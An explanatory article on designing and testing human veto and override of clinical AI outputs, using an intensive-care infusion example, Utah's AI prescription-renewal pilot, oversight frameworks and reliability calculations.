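# Human veto and override of AI outputs in clinical care: design and testing

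## How an AI output becomes a clinical action

Clinical AI systems take data about a patient and return an output meant to change that patient's care, such as a risk score, a suggested dose, a draft prescription or a command to a machine. Many are a type of clinical decision support, an older category of software that gives clinicians recommendations, warnings or predictions about a particular patient. Some newer systems also write orders, and a few carry them out.

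Any AI output can be wrong, and the usual safeguard is a qualified person who can veto it, meaning refuse, pause or stop it. How much a veto protects the patient depends on how far the output has already been acted on. A doctor can easily delete a suggested dose, but cannot take back a drug that has already entered the patient's blood.

### A blood-pressure infusion in intensive care

A hypothetical patient in intensive care has a severe infection that has caused their blood pressure to collapse. A pump delivers noradrenaline (norepinephrine) into a large vein to tighten the blood vessels and raise the pressure. The staff are aiming for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). An AI system reads the pressure continuously and, depending on the hospital's settings, either proposes a new infusion rate or changes the rate itself.

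Too much of the drug is dangerous because excessive pressure increases the heart's need for oxygen and the risk of bleeding. Too little is also dangerous: *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking even brief episodes of low pressure to kidney injury, heart injury and higher mortality. That evidence is an association, and the sickest patients tend to have the lowest pressures anyway, but few intensive care doctors would wait for proof of causation before treating low pressure.

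The body clears noradrenaline within minutes, so if the pump stops suddenly, the vessels relax and blood pressure can fall towards its untreated level before anyone has prepared a replacement. A badly executed veto, such as one that stops the pump abruptly, could therefore do more harm than the AI output it was meant to block, even though stopping is the cautious choice with many other drugs when something looks wrong.

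Fast clearance is also the reason for automating pump adjustments. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that drugs the body eliminates quickly need continual adjustment of the delivery rate. A nurse with other work to do can adjust a pump only occasionally.

### From the measurement to the patient

Suppose someone lowers the patient's bed by ten centimetres and leaves the pressure sensor on its pole. The sensor is then too high relative to the heart and reads 7 or 8 mmHg too low. The true pressure is 69, which calls for no change, but the monitor shows 61.

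The AI system compares 61 with the target of 70 and computes a higher infusion rate, which is reasonable for the number it received. Staff do not normally see this step and can intervene in it only by correcting the input. The person who moved the bed is best placed to do that.

If the system waits for approval, the proposal then appears on a screen beside the current rate. This is the first point at which a person can refuse the output itself, and nothing has to be undone because the rate hasn't changed yet. But a doctor at a workstation down the corridor sees a low pressure and a sensible response to it, with nothing on the screen to suggest a problem at the bedside. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes the doctor even less likely to go and look. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*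 (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of automated treatment devices, lists this bias among the hazards of automation, along with a weaker grasp of the patient's current state and the gradual loss of skills that the machine has taken over.

Once the doctor signs, the proposal becomes an order, an instruction for other people and machines to carry out. If the order is for tablets on an ordinary ward, a pharmacist checks it and a nurse gives the tablets, and either of them can hold it back. The noradrenaline order goes through fewer steps because the pharmacy supplied the drug hours ago and only the rate is changing. If the hospital has connected the software to the pump, the order also no longer goes through a nurse, who would have typed in the new rate, perhaps while looking at the patient.

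The order now travels to the pump as an electronic message, so pressing "cancel" on the workstation helps only if the cancellation also reaches the pump. FDA asks manufacturers to analyse what happens when components lose contact, when a delay makes a command unsafe, and when the machine delivers a different amount from the one the algorithm set. Any of these faults could leave a screen showing one rate while the patient receives another.

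The pump is the actuator, the part that physically delivers the treatment. A veto can prevent the effect of a rate increase only before the pump's motor speeds up. After that, someone at the bedside can still turn the rate down, and because the drug clears so fast, a short excess will often have no lasting effect. A longer excess may already have strained the heart or started a bleed, which no later command can undo.

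In other cases, the action becomes irreversible at a different point. For a tablet, this is when the patient swallows it, which may be days after the software produced its output. For a message containing wrong advice, it is when the patient acts on it. If software wrongly classes a chest X-ray as clear, the harm happens when the patient goes home untreated, and there is no order for a clinician to cancel.

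### Systems that advise, draft and act

Clinical AI systems differ in how much of the path from output to action they complete without a person. Some only display advice. Others draft an order or a message for a person to sign. The rest act directly by sending their output to an actuator or its software equivalent, such as a pharmacy's queue of incoming prescriptions.

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays serves as advice when a radiologist reads the film and treats the software's result as a second opinion, but its role can easily change. One such product, CAD4TB, is used in Tanzania and several other African countries, where an early validation study found an area under the curve of 0.84. This means the software ranks a randomly chosen patient with confirmed tuberculosis above a randomly chosen patient without it about 84 per cent of the time, which leaves many errors for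 a human reader to correct.

Many clinics buy diagnostic AI because they have no radiologist. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes screening programmes in which the AI's classification can determine what happens next without a clinician reviewing it first, and in which patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. The paper places clinical software on a spectrum, from reference tools that answer a clinician's query to systems whose outputs nobody reviews. It defines a diagnostic system as autonomous if the system analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input, produces an output for others to act on, and has no mandatory human review before the action. The last condition depends on how a clinic uses the system, so the same program can be autonomous in one clinic but not in another.

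In the US state of Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has drafted prescription renewals since January 2026 under an agreement that waives some state rules. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their medicines and medical history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it prepares a renewal. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to a treatment plan.

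In the first phase, which covers 250 patients, a licensed physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stresses this safeguard in its reply to the state's medical licensing board, 11 of whose members had asked for a halt to the pilot. In the second phase, the physician reviews the renewal soon after it goes out. ABC News's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still checking every order in early July 2026, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

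The early results give some idea of that change's effect. Over the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in roughly six or seven of every hundred requests, the software would have renewed a prescription and the doctor would not. The sample is small and the doctors work for Doctronic. The disagreements may also have mattered little, since about three months into the pilot the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy put the worst of the reported cases at "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, a doctor who reviews these renewals before they are sent can stop them, while one who reviews them afterwards may find them when the patient has already collected the tablets.

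The pharmacist would then be the last professional on the path. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit manager, notes that the AI renewals are labeled and that a pharmacist may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist can catch a dangerous drug combination this way, but probably not a symptom the patient forgot to mention to the chatbot.

In October 2026, Utah added pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these pilots could eventually supply medicines and care plans with no human review.

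Systems that act on their own outputs are already routine in one area of medicine. A closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself, using each new measurement to correct the last dose. The familiar example is the automatic insulin pump for people with diabetes, which *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* lists among the commercial products built on this technology. A sensor tracks glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and the pump delivers it. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, because requiring approval would defeat most of the device's purpose.

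Researchers have built the same kind of loop for noradrenaline and related drugs. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a simulation of 250 cases by Rinehart and coworkers. Their controller compared blood pressure with a target of 70 mmHg, plus or minus 5, and output an infusion rate. The simulated patient's pressure changed in response to the drug, and the cycle repeated. Pressure stayed within the target range 99.5 per cent of the time when the simulated patients were stable and 88.6 per cent when they were not. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* reports a study of 12 people having abdominal surgery, in which a computer-controlled infusion kept peak (systolic) pressure within 10 per cent of its target for a median of 92 per cent of the operation.

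The best comparison with human control comes from the review by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues of six randomised trials with 215 patients in all. Patients on automated infusions spent about 34 percentage points more of the time in the target range than patients whose staff adjusted the pump by hand, and about 18 points less with low pressure. It is unknown whether they came to less harm, because the estimate for major complications ranges from an 85 per cent reduction to more than a tripling. Most of the trials followed patients through one operation or for two to four hours, and the pooled pressure results come entirely from patients having or recovering from surgery. The one trial in septic shock, the condition of the invented patient, instead measured how soon patients could come off the drug.

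These controllers also ran on rules and equations that engineers wrote. A learned model may be harder to predict, and FDA leaves machine learning out of its specific recommendations, instead inviting manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. So the evidence that automation can control the dosing of this drug is good, but it does not extend to an AI system running overnight in a septic patient.

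Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by operating other programs, act without a pump. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, November 2026) describes agents that operate electronic health records and insurers' websites to handle referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals an insurer gives before it will pay for a treatment. This office work affects patients, because a referral sent to the wrong clinic can delay a diagnosis by weeks.

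Agents are harder to supervise than a closed loop. A nurse watching an infusion has a pressure and a rate to follow, while someone watching an agent has to follow a stream of plans, page visits and form entries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this stream comes faster than a person can meaningfully review it, and that checking the finished result is no substitute because some steps may be hard or impossible to reverse. Laws such as the EU AI Act nevertheless require effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

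The noradrenaline system could take any of the three forms. It could warn staff that the pressure is low and leave the response to them, fill in the new rate and wait for a signature, or send the rate straight to the pump, possibly after a short interval in which someone can object. If the sensor is in the wrong place, all three forms start from the same false reading of 61. In the first two, a doctor has to agree before the patient receives more of the drug, and might first ask the nurse to check the sensor. In the third, the pump speeds up unless someone notices and intervenes.

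The question has become more pressing because Utah's prescribing pilots and the new office agents are bringing AI systems that act, once confined to a few specialised devices, into everyday care. If a clinician is busy or absent and does nothing, an error by a system that only advises has no effect, but an error by a system that acts goes through.

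## What a veto is and what it must achieve

A veto is a qualified person's decision that prevents or ends the effect of an AI system's output. A nurse who presses a broken stop key has only attempted a veto, and the patient is no better off than if nobody had noticed the problem. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such controls "pseudo-options" because the person only seems to influence the system.

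### Rejecting, pausing, stopping, overriding and reversing

Suppose the noradrenaline pump is running at 6 millilitres an hour and the AI system computes a new rate of 8. Rejecting the output means refusing that one change before it takes effect. The rate stays at 6 and the system keeps running. It may well propose 8 again a minute later, since its input hasn't changed.

A pause keeps the system from acting for a limited time, say ten minutes while the nurse re-levels the pressure sensor, and then the system resumes by itself. A stop ends automatic operation until somebody starts it again. The two can look identical when the nurse presses the button, but if another patient then needs the nurse for half an hour, a system on a ten-minute pause will have been adjusting the drug unwatched for twenty minutes.

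Overriding means replacing the output with one's own decision, as when the doctor sees a rate of 8 and enters 5. This adds a second way to be wrong, because the doctor may choose a bad rate as well as refuse a good one.

Reversal undoes an action already taken. Turning the pump back from 8 to 6 reverses the setting, but the extra drug stays in the patient until the body clears it. Reversal is therefore a repair, not a kind of veto, though a late veto often requires a reversal afterwards.

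The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices once the relevant provisions apply to them. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

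The first group of powers concerns single outputs and the second concerns the running system. A product could offer one without the other. For example, a pump might let the nurse correct any rate but not switch off automatic adjustment, so the nurse would have to correct the rate again every minute.

The Act does not define these verbs, and it requires the powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues see legal uncertainty in that wording because someone must decide case by case which powers each system needs. A planned European standard, EN 18229-1, should turn the article into engineering measures, but it was still in development in February 2026, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

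### What makes a system controllable

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (TS 8200), covers the machine's side. It defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent that exercises control. A control point is any part of the system's interface where a controller can do so, such as a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The infusion has at least three control points: the pump's keypad, its network connection, and the workstation button that turns automatic adjustment on and off.

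Taking over a set of control points is called engagement of control, and releasing them is called disengagement. A handover needs both. If the nurse types a lower rate at the keypad while the AI system still controls the network connection, the pump has two controllers, and the nurse's rate lasts only until the next automatic command.

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain one. For example, if a doctor presses stop at a workstation and no confirmation appears, the pump counts as unsafe until someone finds out whether it stopped.

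A system can also operate correctly and be unsafe. With the misplaced sensor, the infusion system works as its designers specified, but the patient is still in danger.

In the specification, an out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because communication has failed. A pump that loses its network connection while running at 8 millilitres an hour may continue at that rate, whatever anyone does at the workstation.

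ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must give the controller enough information about its state to control it, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. A nurse has to guess what to command if a pump executes commands but displays nothing, and cannot stop the pump if it displays its rate but does not respond to the stop key.

A system can meet both conditions and still let an error through. In the case of the lowered bed, the workstation correctly displays the signal and the rate, and the stop works, but the doctor sees no reason to use it. The specification therefore treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It also leaves open who the controller is, or whether it is a person, so a system could meet both conditions in a hospital where nobody on the night shift has permission to control it.

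### Cases that test the definitions

A doctor who thinks a rate of 8 is too high but lets it stand has not vetoed it, and the hospital will probably record the case as agreement. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, gives one reason people hold back, which is fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. If the software only gives advice, however, doing nothing is a complete veto, because the advice has no effect unless the doctor acts on it.

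Dismissing a warning is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the ordering system warns of bleeding, and the doctor proceeds. This fits the wording of Article 14, because the warning is an output and the doctor has overridden it. But the warning was meant to prevent a treatment, so overriding it removes a safeguard, whereas overriding an infusion rate applies one.

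Mixing the two makes any count of overrides hard to interpret. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests override frequency as one measure of whether oversight is working. In a hospital, a high frequency could mean that doctors are rejecting wrong doses or that they are dismissing correct warnings.

A veto may also come after the drug has entered the vein. It can still stop the rest of an infusion, but it is too late to prevent any of a single injection from reaching the patient. The output has been reversed in the sense that the order may now read "cancelled", but only an antidote or supportive treatment can counter the drug, and these carry their own risks. ISO/IEC warn, with manufacturing in mind, that some changes a system makes to its surroundings are irreversible, and this applies at least as well to changes in a patient's body.

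In the last case, the doctor signs without reading. The doctor could have refused and the system waited for an answer, so formally a human approved the dose. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites EU data protection guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on fully automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. Under those guidelines, a person who routinely applies automatic results without any actual influence on them does not count as involved. The rule determines a decision's legal status, not its safety, but it suggests a good practical test: there was no human check if the doctor would have signed for 80 millilitres an hour as readily as for 8.

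### From "a human can veto" to "the system is safe"

People who defend a clinical AI system often point to the human who can stop it, as Utah's commerce department did in defending the prescription pilot. The inference from "a human can veto" to "the system is safe" needs five premises:

1. The person has time to notice the output and respond before it does harm.
2. The person judges rightly which outputs are unsafe.
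3. The person is free to act, with permission to intervene and no reason to fear doing so.
4. The stop reaches the patient's treatment and leaves it in a safe state.
5. The stop stays in force until someone with the authority to lift it does so.

Any one of them can fail alone. In the lowered-bed case, the pump may speed up before the doctor has looked at the screen. The doctor may look and see nothing wrong. A nurse who has noticed the sensor may believe that only a doctor may interrupt the system. The nurse may press stop on the workstation while the pump is offline. Or the veto may work until the software restarts after an update and resumes automatic control based on the same false reading.

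Even if all five premises hold, they show only that a person can keep a bad output from harming the patient. The system's outputs may still be poor, and the person's own choice of treatment may be no better.

### Why five good links make a weak chain

Engineers describe components as being in series when the failure of any one of them fails the whole, the definition used in GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*. The five premises are in series too. If each holds 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is

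0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

23 of every 100 dangerous outputs get past a veto if each of its five parts works 19 times in 20. Medical Algorithms' *Calculating medication error rates* reproduces a health care table with the same result: five steps with a 5 per cent error rate give a cumulative error rate of 23 per cent, corrected from the 33 per cent originally printed. In the same table, 25 steps with a 1 per cent error rate give 22 per cent. The longer chain is relevant because each premise contains smaller steps. For a stop to reach the treatment, the button, the workstation, the network and the pump must all work.

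For the chain to hold 95 per cent of the time, each of its five links must hold about 99 per cent of the time. The weakest link also limits what improvements elsewhere can achieve. If clinicians recognise only 60 per cent of unsafe outputs and the other four links each hold 95 per cent of the time, the chain holds 49 per cent of the time. Making the stop button perfect raises that to 51 per cent, while improving recognition to 80 per cent instead raises it to 65 per cent.

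The multiplication assumes independence, which ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* explains as meaning that one component's failure does not influence another's. That is rarely true on a hospital ward, where one understaffed night can weaken several links together. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to a person's knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions, and time pressure as a threat to their knowledge and power to intervene.

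This need not make the average worse; the danger lies in when the failures occur. If five links each hold 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain holds at least 75 per cent of the time, if the failures never overlap, and at most 95 per cent, if they always coincide. If the failures are independent, the chain holds 77 per cent of the time, which is already near the bottom of that range.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five links holds 99 per cent of the time on nine shifts out of ten and 59 per cent of the time on the tenth, with the links independent within any one shift. Each link still averages 95 per cent. The whole chain holds 95 per cent of the time on ordinary shifts and 7 per cent on bad ones. Its average is 86 per cent, higher than the 77 per cent expected if every link held 95 per cent of the time on every shift. But hurried staff are also more likely to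 move a bed and forget the sensor, so dangerous outputs may be more common on bad shifts. If half of them occur on those shifts, the veto catches only 51 per cent of dangerous outputs. A hospital that measured each link only on quiet weekdays would miss this problem.

Independence matters even more for backups. If two doctors each miss one unsafe output in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But the second doctor adds very little if both are looking at the same false pressure of 61. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person check high-stakes decisions independently. For this infusion, the better second checker is a nurse at the bedside who can see where the sensor is hanging.

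The AI system's own error rate matters as much as the veto's reliability. With a veto that works 77 per cent of the time, a dangerous output gets through about once in 43,000 outputs if the system produces one in 10,000, and about once in 430 if it produces one in 100. The same checklist treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of poor design, and advises against using such a system until its makers have dealt with the risks.

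### How the premises compare with theories of oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from it four conditions that a person must meet to be effective. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived doctor may lack. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

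*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances.

| Premise | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
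|---|---|---|
| Time | Causal power, epistemic access | Timely information, feasible intervention |
| Right judgement | Epistemic access, self-control | Information available, detected and interpreted |
| Freedom to act | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions | Capability, including authority and willingness |
| Effect on treatment | Causal power | Feasible intervention |
| Persistence | No separate condition | No separate condition |

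The two frameworks match the five premises only loosely, because the frameworks describe a person's situation while the premises cover the steps of one veto, from the screen to the patient. Both frameworks are also conceptual. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their links between working conditions and effectiveness still need empirical research. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a documentation template for four fields, including head scans and automatic insulin delivery.

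The frameworks do expose a gap in the five premises, which take the person's motives for granted. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. Strict turnaround targets in a radiology department could similarly discourage doctors from vetoing outputs, even if nobody forbids it. Freedom to act therefore requires incentives that don't discourage a veto, as well as permission to make one.

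Neither framework separately requires that a veto persist. Persistence matters in a closed loop, which recalculates continuously, because the same error can return if a stop lapses. It hardly matters for many other decisions; a rejected job recommendation, for example, does not usually come back a minute later. Gaube and colleagues do have overseers keep monitoring after they intervene, which would reveal a restart if someone is still watching.

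Their insulin example shows how uneven the links can be. The person with diabetes is the main overseer, with full authority to override a suggested dose or switch off the automation. They can also check the sensor reading against symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, or with a finger-prick test, so they have better independent evidence than the doctor at the workstation. But the system also adjusts insulin while they sleep, when a veto depends on an alarm waking them in time.

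## Waiting for approval or acting unless stopped

A clinical AI system can wait for a person's approval before it acts, or it can act unless someone objects in time. Both designs can show the same proposal with the same two buttons, and they differ only when nobody presses either. That difference determines whether a veto still works when the person can't respond. An insulin pump, for example, keeps dosing while its user sleeps, even though the user has full authority over it.

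### Levels of automation

MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished waiting for approval from acting unless stopped in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater robots. They ranked ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out, and at level 10 the computer decides what to do and whether to tell anyone. Above level 1, the computer first lists options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at level 6 it selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards.

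*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a later version of the scale, in which level 6 allows the human "a restricted time to veto". The earlier version allowed "plenty" of time, and most of the difficulty with acting unless stopped is in deciding how much time to allow.

The same paper separates four jobs (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and notes that a system can operate at a different level for each. The noradrenaline system might wait for a signature before it changes the pump (level 5) but collect and interpret the pressure signal with no human involved. In the lowered-bed case, the error enters while the system is gathering information, three steps before the doctor's approval, so the doctor has no chance to question it directly at that stage.

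Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, called the two defaults management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the pilot agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Airline pilots surveyed by Olson and Sarter for *Automation Management Strategies* (2000) generally preferred management by consent, but they were more willing to accept management by exception under heavy workload or time pressure and for less critical tasks.

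Their preference assumes that pilots will notice a bad proposal when asked to approve it. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction itself combined incompatible goals. In others, the instruction was sensible but the automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They missed the second kind most often, particularly when the automation did more than they expected.

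The experiment did not include management by exception, so it cannot show which default is safer. It does show that requiring consent gives little protection against an error the person fails to recognise. A doctor who sees nothing wrong with a rate of 8 millilitres an hour will approve it if asked and will not stop it if the system acts without approval, so the patient gets the same dose. The choice of default matters when a person would have refused an output but did not get to it in time.

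### The time condition

A veto can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to act + time for the command to arrive < time from output to harm.

Each term has a different remedy. A louder alarm shortens the time it takes to notice a problem but not the time it takes to judge it. Showing the sensor's height beside the pressure might shorten the time to judge. The right-hand side depends on the drug and on any waiting period (called a veto window) that the designers add.

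Suppose the AI system announces a rise from 6 to 8 millilitres an hour and waits 60 seconds before sending it to the pump. Suppose also that staff who ought to refuse take 40 seconds on average, and that their response times follow an exponential distribution. This means that somebody who has not yet responded is equally likely to do so in any coming second. Half the responses arrive within 28 seconds, and a few take minutes. The share that arrives after the window closes is

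e^(−60/40) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

About 22 per cent of needed vetoes come too late to stop the pump from speeding up. If the "reject" command takes five seconds to cross the network, staff have only 55 seconds to respond, and the figure rises to 25 per cent. On a busy night when the average response takes 80 seconds, it is 47 per cent even without that delay.

Lengthening the window helps most at first. However, the exponential model is overly optimistic because it leaves out the times when nobody is nearby to respond. The table adds a case in which, one time in ten, nobody is near enough to respond before the window closes.

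| Design | Late vetoes, staff always within reach | Late vetoes, nobody within reach one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60-second window | 22% | 30% |
| 120-second window | 5% | 14% |
| 180-second window | 1% | 11% |
| Approval before action | 0% | 0% |

Tripling the window nearly eliminates late vetoes when someone is present, but the figures in the last column stay at 10 per cent or more for any window of a few minutes. Requiring approval before action removes the problem, because the system sends a proposal to the pump only after someone approves it.

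An override that comes after the veto window has closed can sometimes still prevent harm. Noradrenaline takes a minute or two to raise blood pressure, and moderately raised pressure usually takes longer than that to do damage. A nurse who turns the pump back down after 90 seconds has therefore missed the window but may still have met the time condition. There is no such margin with a single injection.

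When the proposal is right and the pressure really has fallen to 61, waiting prolongs the low pressure. A 180-second window delays every correct increase by three minutes unless staff can also approve early. When a nurse is at the bedside, approval before action can be quicker than a window, with an average wait of 40 seconds against a fixed 60. But if the nurse is with another patient for twenty minutes, the pressure stays low for twenty minutes. A 60-second window with an "approve now" button cuts the average wait to about 31 seconds and keeps every wait to a minute or less, but it allows the late vetoes in the first row.

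### A diagnosis that waits for a signature

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a medical consultation system that Google researchers designed to require approval before action. It is a "guardrailed" version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, a conversational AI system. The patient describes the problem in a text chat, and g-AMIE asks questions until it has enough information to list possible diagnoses. During the chat it may not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A second AI component checks every reply and removes any such advice. Before the chat ends, the patient sees a summary and can correct it.

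The system then writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician opens these on a screen that the team designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit both the note and the message, and then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient hears nothing about a diagnosis until the physician has made that decision.

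This design makes the time condition easy to meet, because a patient cannot act on bad advice before the physician has finished reviewing it. The physician can also read the case when convenient, even hours after the chat, whereas earlier designs needed a supervisor to watch live.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in a randomised, blinded study with trained actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE or a clinician took the history and drafted the note and message. The clinicians formed two groups, one of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians oversaw all three groups through the same screen, and independent physicians rated the results. g-AMIE did better than both clinician groups on most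 measures, including history, diagnosis and management plan, and the final decisions after oversight were also better in its cases.

The human groups worked under a rule that doctors do not normally follow, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of intake. Better final decisions may also result more from better drafts than from the physicians' checks. The comparison between the groups does not separately measure how many unsafe drafts the overseeing physicians caught.

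Oversight took less of the physician's time than a full consultation had in earlier research, but the patient may still have to wait. One note reproduced in the paper did not mention that the next steps might require hospital care. If a real patient were in that situation and the draft waited overnight for a signature, requiring approval by default, which blocks bad advice, would also delay the advice to go to hospital.

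### A shock that the patient can hold off

A wearable defibrillator has to act unless stopped, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot approve a shock. People at temporary risk of a lethal heart rhythm wear it as a vest under their clothes. In the best-known model, the LifeVest, electrodes monitor the heart's rhythm continuously. When the software detects a dangerous rhythm, the vest vibrates, then sounds a siren and plays a recorded voice warning bystanders of a shock. A patient who is awake can prevent the shock for as long as they hold down two buttons. If they faint and let go, the electrodes release a conducting gel and the device delivers the shock.

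The buttons let the patient veto a shock and also test whether the patient is conscious. The software cannot directly detect whether the patient has collapsed, but someone who can find and hold two buttons has enough blood reaching the brain to do without an immediate shock. The manufacturer tells relatives never to press the buttons, because they could hold off a shock that an unconscious patient needs.

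The waiting time depends on the rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps no blood, and the standard setting delivers a shock about 25 seconds after detection. In ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that some people stay awake through, the standard setting allows about 60 seconds, and the doctor can lengthen it. A three-minute window would catch almost every late veto in the infusion example, but it would be far too long for ventricular fibrillation, because without resuscitation each minute before the shock lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10 per cent.

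Some patients still receive shocks they do not need. In *Aggregate National Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, Chung and colleagues (2010) analysed the manufacturer's records of 3,569 US patients. Of these, 67 (1.9 per cent) received inappropriate shocks, slightly more than the 59 who had a sustained dangerous rhythm. Later studies found lower rates. In the WEARIT-II registry of 2,000 patients (Kutyifa and colleagues, 2015), 10 patients (0.5 per cent) had an inappropriate shock and 22 had an appropriate one. In the randomised trial reported in *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin and colleagues, 2018), 9 of the 1,524 people assigned to the vest had an inappropriate shock and 20 had an appropriate one.

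An inappropriate shock to a conscious person usually means that the veto failed. The person may have slept through the vibration or not understood what to do when the siren sounded. Published rates are based on the number of patients shocked and leave out the alarms that patients silenced. Without the total number of false alarms, it is impossible to calculate the share of needed vetoes that arrive in time, which was 22 per cent in the infusion example.

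Few cardiologists would change the default on this evidence. An unneeded shock is painful and frightening, and occasionally disturbs a normal rhythm, but ventricular fibrillation is nearly always fatal without a shock.

### Utah's move from one default to the other

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals began by requiring approval before the AI could act, and the plan is to phase out that requirement. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. The patient answers the chatbot's questions and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. If the pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

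A physician approves renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision after it is made. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Patients can ask for a physician throughout.

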